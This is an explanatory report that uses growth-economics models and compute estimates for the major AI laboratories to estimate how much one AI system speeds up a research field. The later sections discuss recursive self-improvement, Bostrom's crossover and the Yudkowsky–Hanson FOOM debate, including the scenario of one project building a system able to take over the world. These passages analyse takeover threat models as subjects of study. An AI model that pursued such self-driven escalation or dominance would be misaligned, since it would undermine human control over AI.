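# How much one AI system can speed up research as a whole

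## What is being estimated

A new AI system can speed up both the work of the people who use it and the progress of their field. The effect on the field is usually much smaller, because most of a field's results come from people who don't have the system. Growth economists have long used a few equations to relate research effort to the knowledge it produces, and the same equations can be used to estimate how much one system adds to the progress of a whole field.

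Suppose a laboratory does 5 per cent of the research in its field, and a new AI system makes its researchers twice as productive, so that they do work that would otherwise have taken twice the people and equipment. If the field was doing 100 units of research, 5 of them in this laboratory, it now does the equivalent of 105. If progress is proportional to effort, the field moves 5 per cent faster, and a result that was twenty years away arrives after about nineteen. The change would be hard to notice from the field's yearly results alone, even though the laboratory's own staff would see their output double.

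### Effort, progress and productivity

Research effort, written R, is all the inputs to research (people, AI labour, equipment, computing power) combined into one quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build this quantity for AI research from human researchers, AI systems doing research, and the computing power used in experiments. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Their method assumes that human and AI labour draw on existing knowledge in the same way. This is a large assumption, but it lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI systems will do as researchers.

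Research progress is the yearly percentage growth in what a field can do. In AI, a convenient measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given capability takes half as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

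Research productivity is progress divided by effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated it for the United States since the 1930s, measuring progress by growth in the economy's overall productivity. Research effort rose 23-fold, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Nearly all of that fall comes from the increase in effort, since growth slowed by less than half.

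The doubled laboratory's productivity multiple, k, is its output per unit of original inputs with the system, divided by the same measure without the system at the same date. So k can be 2 even in a field where research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen for decades. The AI system's contribution counts as higher research productivity if only people are counted as inputs, but as more research effort if AI labour is counted too. The arithmetic above counts AI labour as an input, and R includes it throughout.

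### The idea production function

The equation that links effort to progress goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts them. His modified model leads to the idea production function:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the new knowledge added per year, and R is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of knowledge, or research progress, as R^λ · A^(−β). More effort raises this rate, and more accumulated knowledge lowers it if β is above zero.

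Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to simultaneous effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only 1.41, because some of the additional researchers duplicate or get in the way of work that others are doing. In the opening example a λ of 0.5 would cut the field's gain from 5 per cent to about 2.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research inputs, which points to a λ below 1.

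β (beta) expresses how fast further progress gets harder. With β at 1, a field that has doubled its knowledge gets half the growth rate from the same effort. For computer chips, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at only about 0.2. Each doubling of chip density then calls for about 15 per cent more research effort to keep up the pace. That sounds mild, but 21 such doublings compound to an 18-fold increase, which is roughly how much chip research grew after the early 1970s while density went on doubling every two years.

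The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. It is the percentage by which a permanent 1 per cent increase in effort raises knowledge in the long run. If r is 0.5, a field that permanently raises its effort by 10 per cent ends up with about 5 per cent more knowledge than it otherwise would have. When effort and knowledge both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of effort, and most rough estimates are calculated this way. The values below are based on λ = 1.

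| Field | β | r | Effort needed to hold the pace after knowledge doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Jones) | about 3 | about 0.33 | 8 times |
| Computer chips (Jones) | about 0.2 | about 5 | 1.15 times |
| AI algorithms (Cunningham and colleagues) | about 1 | about 1 | 2 times |

These numbers depend on the units of A. A field that counted the square of chip density as its knowledge would report an r twice as high without having discovered anything more. The AI figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues get it by comparing a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency with a threefold yearly growth in effort, and they assume the growth in effort partly because nobody outside the laboratories knows how spending divides among the inputs. They also list an estimate of tenfold yearly gains, which would push r above 2. More generally, Erdil and colleagues report that in practice,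 often no available measure of effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference at all (λ = 0). Hardly anyone believes that assumption, so the problem more likely lies in the data, and the function is better suited to organising an estimate than to supplying precise constants.

When β is above zero, a one-off, permanent increase in effort raises the pace of research only temporarily. The initial gain in pace depends on λ, and it fades as the field reaches the harder problems sooner. The level of knowledge stays higher than it would otherwise have been, by an amount that depends on r. Suppose the opening case were AI research, with r at 1 and efficiency tripling every year. A permanent five per cent increase in effort would eventually make efficiency five per cent higher than otherwise, which is equal to sixteen days of progress at that rate.

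Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that an ordinary innovation raises growth only while its adoption spreads, whereas an "invention in the method of invention" gives a sustained increase in growth by making research itself cheaper. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in the second class. If β is above zero, though, a single cut in the cost of research raises growth only temporarily, like any other one-off increase in research effort. If β is 3 and the economy grows by one or two per cent a year, half of the extra growth is gone after twelve to twenty-three years. The effect is long-lasting by most standards, but it becomes permanent only if the tool keeps improving.

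### The field, the leading laboratory and the feedback loop

Discussions of AI and research often conflate three questions: how much the whole field speeds up, how far one laboratory pulls ahead of the rest, and whether the speed-up leads to further speed-up. The doubled laboratory speeds up the field by at most a few per cent. Its lead depends on how much it keeps to itself and how much it learns from others. Whether there is a feedback loop depends on what the laboratory studies. In agriculture, a research tool can speed up the field without such a loop, because a better variety of wheat does not do the research that produces the next one. In AI research the product may itself do research, which could allow self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution without any growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs.

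The confusion has a history. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* follows a debate that began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over "FOOM", a rapid and localised jump in the intelligence of an AI that improves itself. That one word takes in a pace, a lead and a loop, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the others. (Hanson later argued over much the same ground with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

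This report estimates the pace multiple, m, which is the whole field's rate of progress with the system divided by its rate without it. The other two questions matter where their answers change m. A laboratory that gets far ahead may come to provide a larger share of the field's effective effort, and a feedback loop would make k grow from year to year.

### Two meanings of total progress

"The field's progress" can mean either the sum of everyone's contributions or the level that the best laboratory has reached.

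If twenty laboratories each publish five findings a year, and no two findings are the same, every laboratory learns 100 new things a year. If one laboratory doubles its output, that number becomes 105, and the sum and the best level both rise 5 per cent faster. If all twenty instead keep their findings secret and the leader doubles its output, the sum still goes from 100 to 105 findings a year, but the best level rises twice as fast, because the leader now adds ten findings a year to its own stock instead of five.

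The reverse can also happen. If the leader goes without the system while its nineteen rivals adopt it, the total rises from 100 to 195 findings a year, while the leader still adds five. If the leader began two years ahead, the best level anywhere rises no faster than before for two years, until the rivals catch up.

Real fields lie between these cases. Jones points out that nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of ideas from its own researchers, and that essentially all countries eventually benefit from ideas created elsewhere. But ideas can take a long time to spread, and AI companies hold back some of what they know. Cunningham and colleagues observe that findings on how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves with scale remain largely unpublished. They also warn that during a self-sustaining acceleration, even small gaps in technical skill between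 companies could turn into large gaps in capability.

The idea production function, with R standing for everyone's effort, describes the sum, provided that findings reach the common stock of knowledge. Public scores of AI models mostly track the best level. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number, and the highest number makes the news. That number may jump because the whole field has sped up or because one company has kept a good idea to itself. Estimating m from the top score therefore requires an assumption about how much the companies learn from each other.

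### The world without the system

Every estimate of m compares the world with the system to a world without it, and the choice of that second world can change the answer more than any of the measurements. The second world should lack this system but keep everyone else's work, including rival AI systems. It should also keep the system's users, doing research with whatever they would otherwise have had.

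Suppose that without the new system, the laboratory in the opening example would have used a competitor's product that makes its researchers 1.6 times as productive as they are with no AI. The laboratory's 5 units of effort would then have counted as 8, and the field's total would have been 103. The new system brings the total to 105, so the field gains 1.9 per cent from it. Compared with a world in which the laboratory has no AI, the gain from the new system would be the full 5 per cent, and the gain from the competing product would be 3 per cent by the same reasoning. Those gains add up to 8 per cent, but the field's effort has grown by only 5 per cent.

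A before-and-after comparison is also misleading because research effort in AI has grown so quickly that the field would look different a year after any release, whatever the release did. The remedy is to hold the other inputs fixed, as the definition of elasticity requires. For a comparison over several years, this means assuming that other laboratories keep hiring, publishing and releasing systems as they would have without the new system, rather than freezing the rest of the field on the day of the release. Some of those laboratories' systems may soon match the new one.

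With m and its comparison world defined, the estimate goes through these steps:

1. Measure the research effort already under way in the field, and the effort share, s, that uses the system.
2. Calculate how large k would have to be, given s, for the whole field to move noticeably faster.
3. Compare that k with the differences in productivity that economists already find between firms and between research groups.
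4. Measure the k that the system really gives its users.
5. Turn the added effort into added progress, allowing for duplication and for scarce inputs that AI cannot replace.
6. Take off whatever others would have found or built anyway.
7. Follow the system as it spreads, since s may start near zero and grow for years.
8. Combine the results into a value for m and check it against the field's actual record.

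## Measuring the research effort already under way

The field's total effort and the share of it that uses the new system both depend on whose work one counts as part of the field. Leaving out people whose findings the field relies on makes any single laboratory look more important than it is, while including a lot of unrelated work makes it look less important than it is.

Estimates of research effort can vary widely depending on what is counted. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found 18-fold growth from 1971 to 2014. But chip firms do other research too. The semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, their estimate fell to 8-fold. A broader count, with half weight for conglomerates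 and makers of memory chips, gave 26-fold growth.

Intel's own research effort grew 347-fold, far more than any of these figures, because in 1971 it was a young company with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Using Intel's growth to represent the whole field would have overstated the growth in effort by a factor of about twenty. Estimates for AI risk the same error, because most of the public figures come from one or two companies that are growing very quickly.

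### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is a headcount. It leaves out equipment and AI labour, and it counts a beginner the same as the best researcher in the field. It also tends to include people who do no research, since companies usually report their total staff.

Research spending covers equipment as well as people, but it has to be deflated, or divided by the price of what it buys. Bloom and colleagues divide it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $200 million a year when that income is $100,000 has 2,000 "effective researchers", whether it spends the money on salaries or microscopes. Without this step, a laboratory that kept the same staff while wages doubled would seem to have doubled its effort. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less. However, the average graduate may have become less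 able as more people went to college. Graduate income would then understate how much the cost of hiring a good researcher has risen, and the method would overstate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they deflated by GDP per person instead.

Computing power is a third measure of research effort in AI. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would have the same peak speed. Chips are easier to track than researchers because data centres are large and information about their power supply is often public. But the count leaves out people, and it includes chips used to answer customers' questions as well as those used to run experiments.

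### Effort that only holds the pace

Jones had disputed, for whole economies, the assumption that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. Bloom and colleagues used deflated spending to test that assumption field by field. In chips, 18 times the research effort produced no faster growth, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. They also found declines in every other field they studied.

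| Field | Measure of progress | Fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% |
| Medicine | Lower mortality from cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| US economy | Growth in overall productivity | 5.1% |

For crops, they counted only research on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection, not work on machinery, farm management or storage. They also looked at a sample of companies, for which the data are poorer. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of these companies, by around 10 per cent a year on average.

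Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, so new lines of research have not made up for declines in old ones. It has also fallen in the studies of single fields, so total effort did not rise only because researchers spread over more products while each team remained as productive as before. Useful ideas from other fields cannot explain the results either, since they would make a field's own research look more productive.

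Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on the paper from a US economics think tank, raises a further objection to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was at the start. Unsurprisingly, the next doubling, which adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this when they write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The objection does not affect the arithmetic of the pace multiple, because it too measures progress as a percentage.

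Most fields must therefore keep adding effort just to hold their pace. Chip research has had to double its effort about every ten years, so a system that doubled the effective effort of the entire industry would match ten years of ordinary budget growth. The 5 per cent that the laboratory in the opening example adds to its field would equal less than nine months of that growth. In AI research, if effort has to triple every year to hold the pace, a doubling would equal less than eight months of growth.

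A useful system may therefore cause no visible change in a field's record of progress. Suppose that a field needs 7 per cent more effort each year to keep progress level, that its budgets have stopped growing, and that a new AI system makes up the difference. Progress would have slowed without the system, so after a year m is about 1.07. Now suppose that the budgets would have grown by 7 per cent, but the field's managers buy the system instead. Here m is 1, because the system has saved money without speeding anything up. Progress stays level in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the other inputs were doing. The count of effort therefore has to cover all of them.

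### Staff and computing power in AI research

The total staff of the leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold per year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled figures for four laboratories from a commercial database. In their data, the headcounts of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a similar rate from 2022 to 2024.

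Research staff have probably grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI analysed job postings in 2026 and found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant ratio of researchers to other employees, because their data do not separate the two.

Each laboratory's share of the field's staff is even less certain. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time employees but were still well behind Google DeepMind. However, according to the notes to its *AI companies* database, a count for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Public headcounts are also so infrequent that Epoch AI had to extrapolate them from the previous six months to calculate revenue per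 employee.

Computing power is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' electrical capacity to estimate that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

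Only part of this growth went into research. Research and development (R&D) took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, but only about half of its computing power in 2025. Those proportions imply that its research computing roughly tripled in 2025, while its total computing quadrupled. Spending on research computing rose much less, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Most of that difference comes from newer chips, which do more work per dollar.

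Even within R&D, most computing power goes into smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released, rather than the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI used what is known of the size and duration of the final runs behind OpenAI's releases between spring 2024 and spring 2025 to estimate that they cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the company's spending on R&D computing that year. The R&D total is also partly an estimate. It comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch had to guess how many years the company had spread some of its research costs over.

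Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed a similar pattern to OpenAI. Both had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those costs with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. All these percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

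The distinction matters because experiments help researchers find better methods, whereas a final run mostly applies methods already found. Studies that confuse the two can make large errors. Whitfill and Wu took a reported 1:3 ratio of research to training costs at OpenAI and applied it to estimates of final training runs for all four laboratories in every year. On Epoch's figures, the other R&D computing cost about nine times as much as the final runs, nearly thirty times what a 1:3 ratio gives. A constant error would badly distort the estimated level of research effort, but not its growth rate.

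### Combining the inputs

Staff, experiments and AI labour grow at different rates, and one cannot add researchers to chips. Written out, the spending-weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues use instead is:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is computing power for experiments, and K is the computing power that runs AI systems doing research. Each S is an input's share of spending, and each g is its continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the input grows in a year. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 per cent on staff, 60 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on running AI researchers, and that these inputs grow 2.5-fold, threefold and tenfold in a year. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 1.16, so research effort grows about 3.2-fold.

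A well-run laboratory would move money from staff to experiments if the last dollar spent on experiments produced more research than the last dollar spent on staff. It would stop when an extra dollar added the same amount of research everywhere. At that point, 1 per cent more experimental computing costs 0.6 per cent of the budget and adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. Computing's share of spending therefore equals the elasticity that the calculation needs, so the method doesn't require the true formula for how people and chips combine.

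The proof also assumes that doubling every input doubles R. This doesn't make the result less general, because R is only an index, and λ accounts for any diminishing returns when effort turns into progress.

The assumption about spending is less safe. If laboratories misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares reflect their beliefs, which Cunningham and colleagues still regard as informative. Shortages are another problem, because a laboratory that cannot get all the chips it wants at the going price will spend too little on them, and the spending share will understate how much another chip would add. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent within the year.

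Shares that change quickly cause a different problem. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose this use had reached 5 per cent of all R&D spending by the end of that period. Applying that weight to the whole rise would make effort seem to have grown by 26 per cent. But the weight was far below 5 per cent for most of the period, and letting it rise with use gives an increase of only about 5 per cent. This problem will matter more if the trend continues. Epoch found in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

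One could avoid the weights by dividing total R&D spending by a price index, as Bloom and colleagues do. For AI, the result depends heavily on the index. If spending triples and researchers' pay rises by 10 per cent, deflating by wages gives a 2.7-fold increase in effort. Deflating by the price of computing gives a 3.9-fold increase, based on Epoch's estimate that computing per dollar usually rises by about 30 per cent a year. The right answer lies between the two and depends on the same unpublished shares. Effort in chip research, which Bloom and colleagues measure in people, is therefore not strictly comparable with effort in AI research, where cheaper equipment counts as more effort.

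Laboratories publish very little of the data required for the formula. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI systems for research. They also ask for counts of researchers separate from other staff, spending on experiments over time, total R&D spending with a suitable price index, and the computing power used for models trained since 2024. The available substitutes are rough. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that computing accounts for 57 to 70 per cent of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but those figures include the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs for Anthropic. An older estimate attributed about a third of the cost of developing individual models to researchers' pay. Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that effort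 triples each year is reasonable on this evidence, though it would be hard to rule out doubling or quadrupling.

### One laboratory's share

The effort share, s, can now be estimated for a system that one laboratory keeps to itself and uses in all its research. Computing power is the only input with comparable figures. The table gives Epoch's central estimates for the end of 2025. The last column uses a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but the total is lower because it assumes installation takes three months.

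| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share of all AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 4% |

Among these five laboratories, OpenAI's share of the combined research effort, s, is 28 per cent if each laboratory devotes the same part of its computing to research. Varying OpenAI's computing power across Epoch's 90 per cent interval, with the other four held at their central estimates, gives a range of 22 to 33 per cent. The 28 per cent figure would fall to about 25 per cent if OpenAI had only 20 per cent of the five laboratories' researchers, and research staff made up a third of their R&D spending.

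Estimating s for the wide boundary, all AI research, takes another assumption, because much of the world's remaining AI computing is not used for research. Some of it runs recommendation systems for social media, for example, or serves customers with freely available models. If the five laboratories all spend half of their computing on research, as OpenAI did in 2025, they use about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for it, including 0.87 million at OpenAI. Everyone else has about 9.9 million in total. If a fifth of that goes to AI research, the field uses about 5 million and OpenAI's s is 17 per cent. With a tenth it would be 22 per cent, and with half it would be 11. These values may be too high, since university researchers often work with few chips and a count of computing power gives them almost no weight.

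The wide boundary is right if the laboratories learn a great deal from outside research and m refers to the whole field's stock of knowledge. The narrow boundary suits questions about the most capable models, to the extent that the companies building them rely on their own unpublished work.

Either way, any estimate of s needs a date, because companies' shares of AI computing can change substantially within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing was quadrupling each year while the world's was tripling. Epoch calculates that if two companies began with 20 per cent and kept up that difference in growth, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. It doubts that the growth can last that long, because the chip industry would have to expand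 much faster to supply it.

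## How far one system must outperform everyone else

With a value for s, one can calculate how productive a system must make its users before the whole field moves noticeably faster. Set the field's total effort without the system at 1. The users supply s of that, and everyone else supplies 1 − s. If the system makes its users k times as productive, their part grows to sk, and the total becomes:

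sk + (1 − s) = 1 + s(k − 1)

The idea production function raises effort to the power λ. On the day the system arrives, the stock of knowledge is the same with it as without it, so knowledge cancels out of the comparison. The pace multiple is then:

m = [1 + s(k − 1)]^λ

Rearranging gives the threshold, which is the k that a chosen m requires:

k = 1 + (m^(1/λ) − 1)/s

Suppose a laboratory with 5 per cent of the field's effort had to double the field's pace on its own. If λ is 1, total effort has to rise from 1 to 2. The other laboratories still supply 0.95, so this one must supply 1.05, which is 21 times the 0.05 it supplied before. If λ is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple, so the laboratory must become 61 times as productive.

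| Effort share, s | k for a 10% faster field, λ = 1 | k for a 10% faster field, λ = 0.5 | k to double the pace, λ = 1 | k to double the pace, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 22 | 101 | 301 |
| 5% | 3 | 5.2 | 21 | 61 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6 | 16 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |

For small gains, the field's proportional gain is roughly λ × s × (k − 1). Tripling the productivity (k = 3) of a laboratory with a 5 per cent share of the field (s = 0.05) makes the field about 10 per cent faster if λ is 1, and about 5 per cent faster if λ is 0.5.

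The formula holds only if efforts add up, so that a unit of work from the laboratory with the system can replace a unit from anyone else. It also assumes that laboratories share their results and that nobody outside the group of users changes what they do in response to the system. Even then, m is the initial pace, and the gain fades later if β is above zero.

### Matching the rest of the field

The system's users out-produce everyone else together once sk exceeds 1 − s, which happens at:

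k = (1 − s)/s

This gives 99, 19 and 4 for shares of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. λ does not affect these figures because the comparison is between amounts of effort, not rates of progress. When the laboratory matches everyone else, the field's total effort is 2(1 − s) times its original level, which is nearly double if the laboratory started small. If λ is 1, the field's pace also nearly doubles. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that started with a 5 per cent share would make the field only 38 per cent faster.

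Large laboratories face much lower thresholds. OpenAI accounted for an estimated 17 per cent of all AI research at the end of 2025, and 28 per cent of research at the five leading laboratories. A system that only OpenAI used would therefore have to make the company 4.9 times as productive to match the rest of the field, or 2.6 times as productive to match the other four laboratories. Doubling the pace of all AI research would require a k of about 7 if λ is 1, and about 19 if λ is 0.5. These thresholds depend on s, which is uncertain. For example, the threshold for matching the rest of the field would be 8.1 if OpenAI's share were 11 per cent, and 3.5 if it were 22 per cent.

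### Added effort, rivals and the frontier

Some AI systems do research themselves instead of making existing researchers more productive. Let a be the work such a system adds, as a fraction of the field's original effort. Then m = (1 + a)^λ, which does not depend on s. To double the pace, the system must do as much work as the entire field did before if λ is 1, or three times as much if λ is 0.5. The owner's supply of chips therefore matters a great deal, while the size of its research staff no longer does.

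*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers if AI models could do the work of a mid-level engineer. It estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. A company with a tenth of those chips could run at least 100,000 artificial engineers. If each were worth one researcher, and people had been the only input to research, a would be 10 and the field would move 11 times as fast with λ at 1, or 3.3 times as fast with λ at 0.5. But the company would have no chips left for experiments or customers, so the real figure would be much lower.

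Any estimate of the added effort also has to subtract what the same chips would have done otherwise. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviews arguments that progress will jump suddenly when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives. One argument is that once a single advanced system exists, its developers can cheaply make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of nearly all software, and that a slightly worse program is usually already running on the same machines. The new copies therefore add only the difference between the two programs.

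Rivals may respond to the system by doing less research. If they withdraw effort equal to a fraction w of the field's original total, the new total is 1 + s(k − 1) − w. Suppose the 5 per cent laboratory doubles its productivity and investors then take money out of its competitors. Once the competitors have lost a little over 5 per cent of their own effort, the field is no faster than before. If they lose a tenth, the laboratory needs a k of 2.9 to keep the field at its old pace. The same withdrawal matters little when the advantage is very large, since it raises the k needed to double the pace only from 21 to 22.9.

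Competitors might instead spend more to catch up, which would make w negative. They might also keep their budgets but work on something else. A competitor that switches from problems where the leader is winning to others in the same field will probably duplicate less of the leader's work, so the field would gain more than the formula implies. If the competitor moves to another field, its effort counts as withdrawn.

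The calculation changes most if "progress" means the level of the best laboratory. Let b be the fraction of outside work that this laboratory can use. Its useful effort is s + b(1 − s) without the system and sk + b(1 − s) with it. As long as it stays in the lead, the pace of the frontier rises by:

m = [(sk + b(1 − s)) / (s + b(1 − s))]^λ

When b is 1, this is the original formula, and when b is 0, it reduces to k^λ. The table gives the k that a leader with 5 per cent of the field's effort needs to double the pace of the frontier.

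| Fraction of outside work the leader can use, b | k, λ = 1 | k, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |

A leader that borrows nothing only has to double or quadruple its own productivity, however small it is. But a laboratory that small and isolated probably couldn't lead its field. The large AI companies keep some of their findings to themselves, so b is probably somewhat below 1 for them.

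### Bostrom's crossover

Most disagreements about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world correspond to a term in these formulas. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a single project whose system passes three thresholds. At the human baseline, it matches a representative adult with ordinary access to information and technology. At the crossover, its own actions start to drive most of its further improvement, rather than work by others. At the civilisation baseline, it equals the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity. Bostrom thought a system would more likely go from human level to far beyond it in minutes to years than in decades. He also thought a single project would probably come to dominate unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand.

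The system adds s(k − 1) of extra work to everyone's original effort of 1. If the project builds on the whole field's findings, the crossover comes when s(k − 1) passes 1, and the system becomes the main source of improvement. The field's total effort has doubled by then, which requires a k of 21 for a project with 5 per cent of the field's original effort. A project that learns nothing from outside reaches the crossover at a k of 2, because the system's extra work only has to exceed the project's own original effort.

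*Superintelligence 6* (Grace 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with two imaginary projects that each start a tenth as large as the world. The project that supplies all its own inputs is past the crossover from the start, while the one that the world helps to improve reaches it only once it has grown as large as the world.

Grace also considers how far an ordinary technology company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, which corresponds to a k of 1.0005. A 10 per cent improvement in all of Google's products would make its staff nearly 10 per cent more productive only if those products supported nearly everything the staff did. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments is used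 in a far larger share of an AI laboratory's work than search is of Google's, so its k could be much larger, but even a tool that is central to a laboratory's work can have a k far below 21.

Bostrom's case for a fast transition starts from an equation in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). The equation is close to the idea production function, with R^λ as optimisation power and A^(β−1) as recalcitrance. Recalcitrance rises with knowledge if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1.

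Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow, first because human-level AI would attract money and attention, and later because the system would help improve itself. Grace examined how funding affected progress in renewable energy, a field she chose before looking at the results. Public funding in rich countries jumped around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the measures of progress. This is weak evidence because it covers only one field, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge in investment speeds up research in proportion.

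Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies the equation to a system that contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. With λ at 1, these cases correspond to a return to research, r, of 1 and 0.5. The rough estimate for AI algorithms, an r of about 1, matches the exponential case, but its uncertainty range easily covers both.

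Whichever outcome is right, one project would not necessarily get far ahead of the others, because every laboratory working on the problem faces the same recalcitrance.

### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson's review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias (2014), focuses on this gap. He accepts that machines will probably become better than people at nearly all mental tasks and that economic growth may speed up greatly. But he finds it implausible that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could build a machine that goes within weeks from weaker than one person to strong enough to take over the world, which he calls a "local explosion". He asks "what exactly gives one small project such a huge advantage" when the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can.

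The numbers support Hanson's view if the project is small and its rival is the whole economy. In a discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to out-compete the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. The formula supports his reply. The world economy then produced about $80 trillion a year, so a billion dollars was one part in 80,000, and k would have had to be about 80,000.

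Hanson also considers the reply that better software helps people write still better software. If this feedback works nearly as well outside the project as inside it, the project gains little relative to the world. In the formula, such a tool raises everyone's productivity, which is the same as raising s to 1, so the whole field speeds up by k^λ and no project gains a lead. A project could isolate itself to keep rivals from using its advances, but it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

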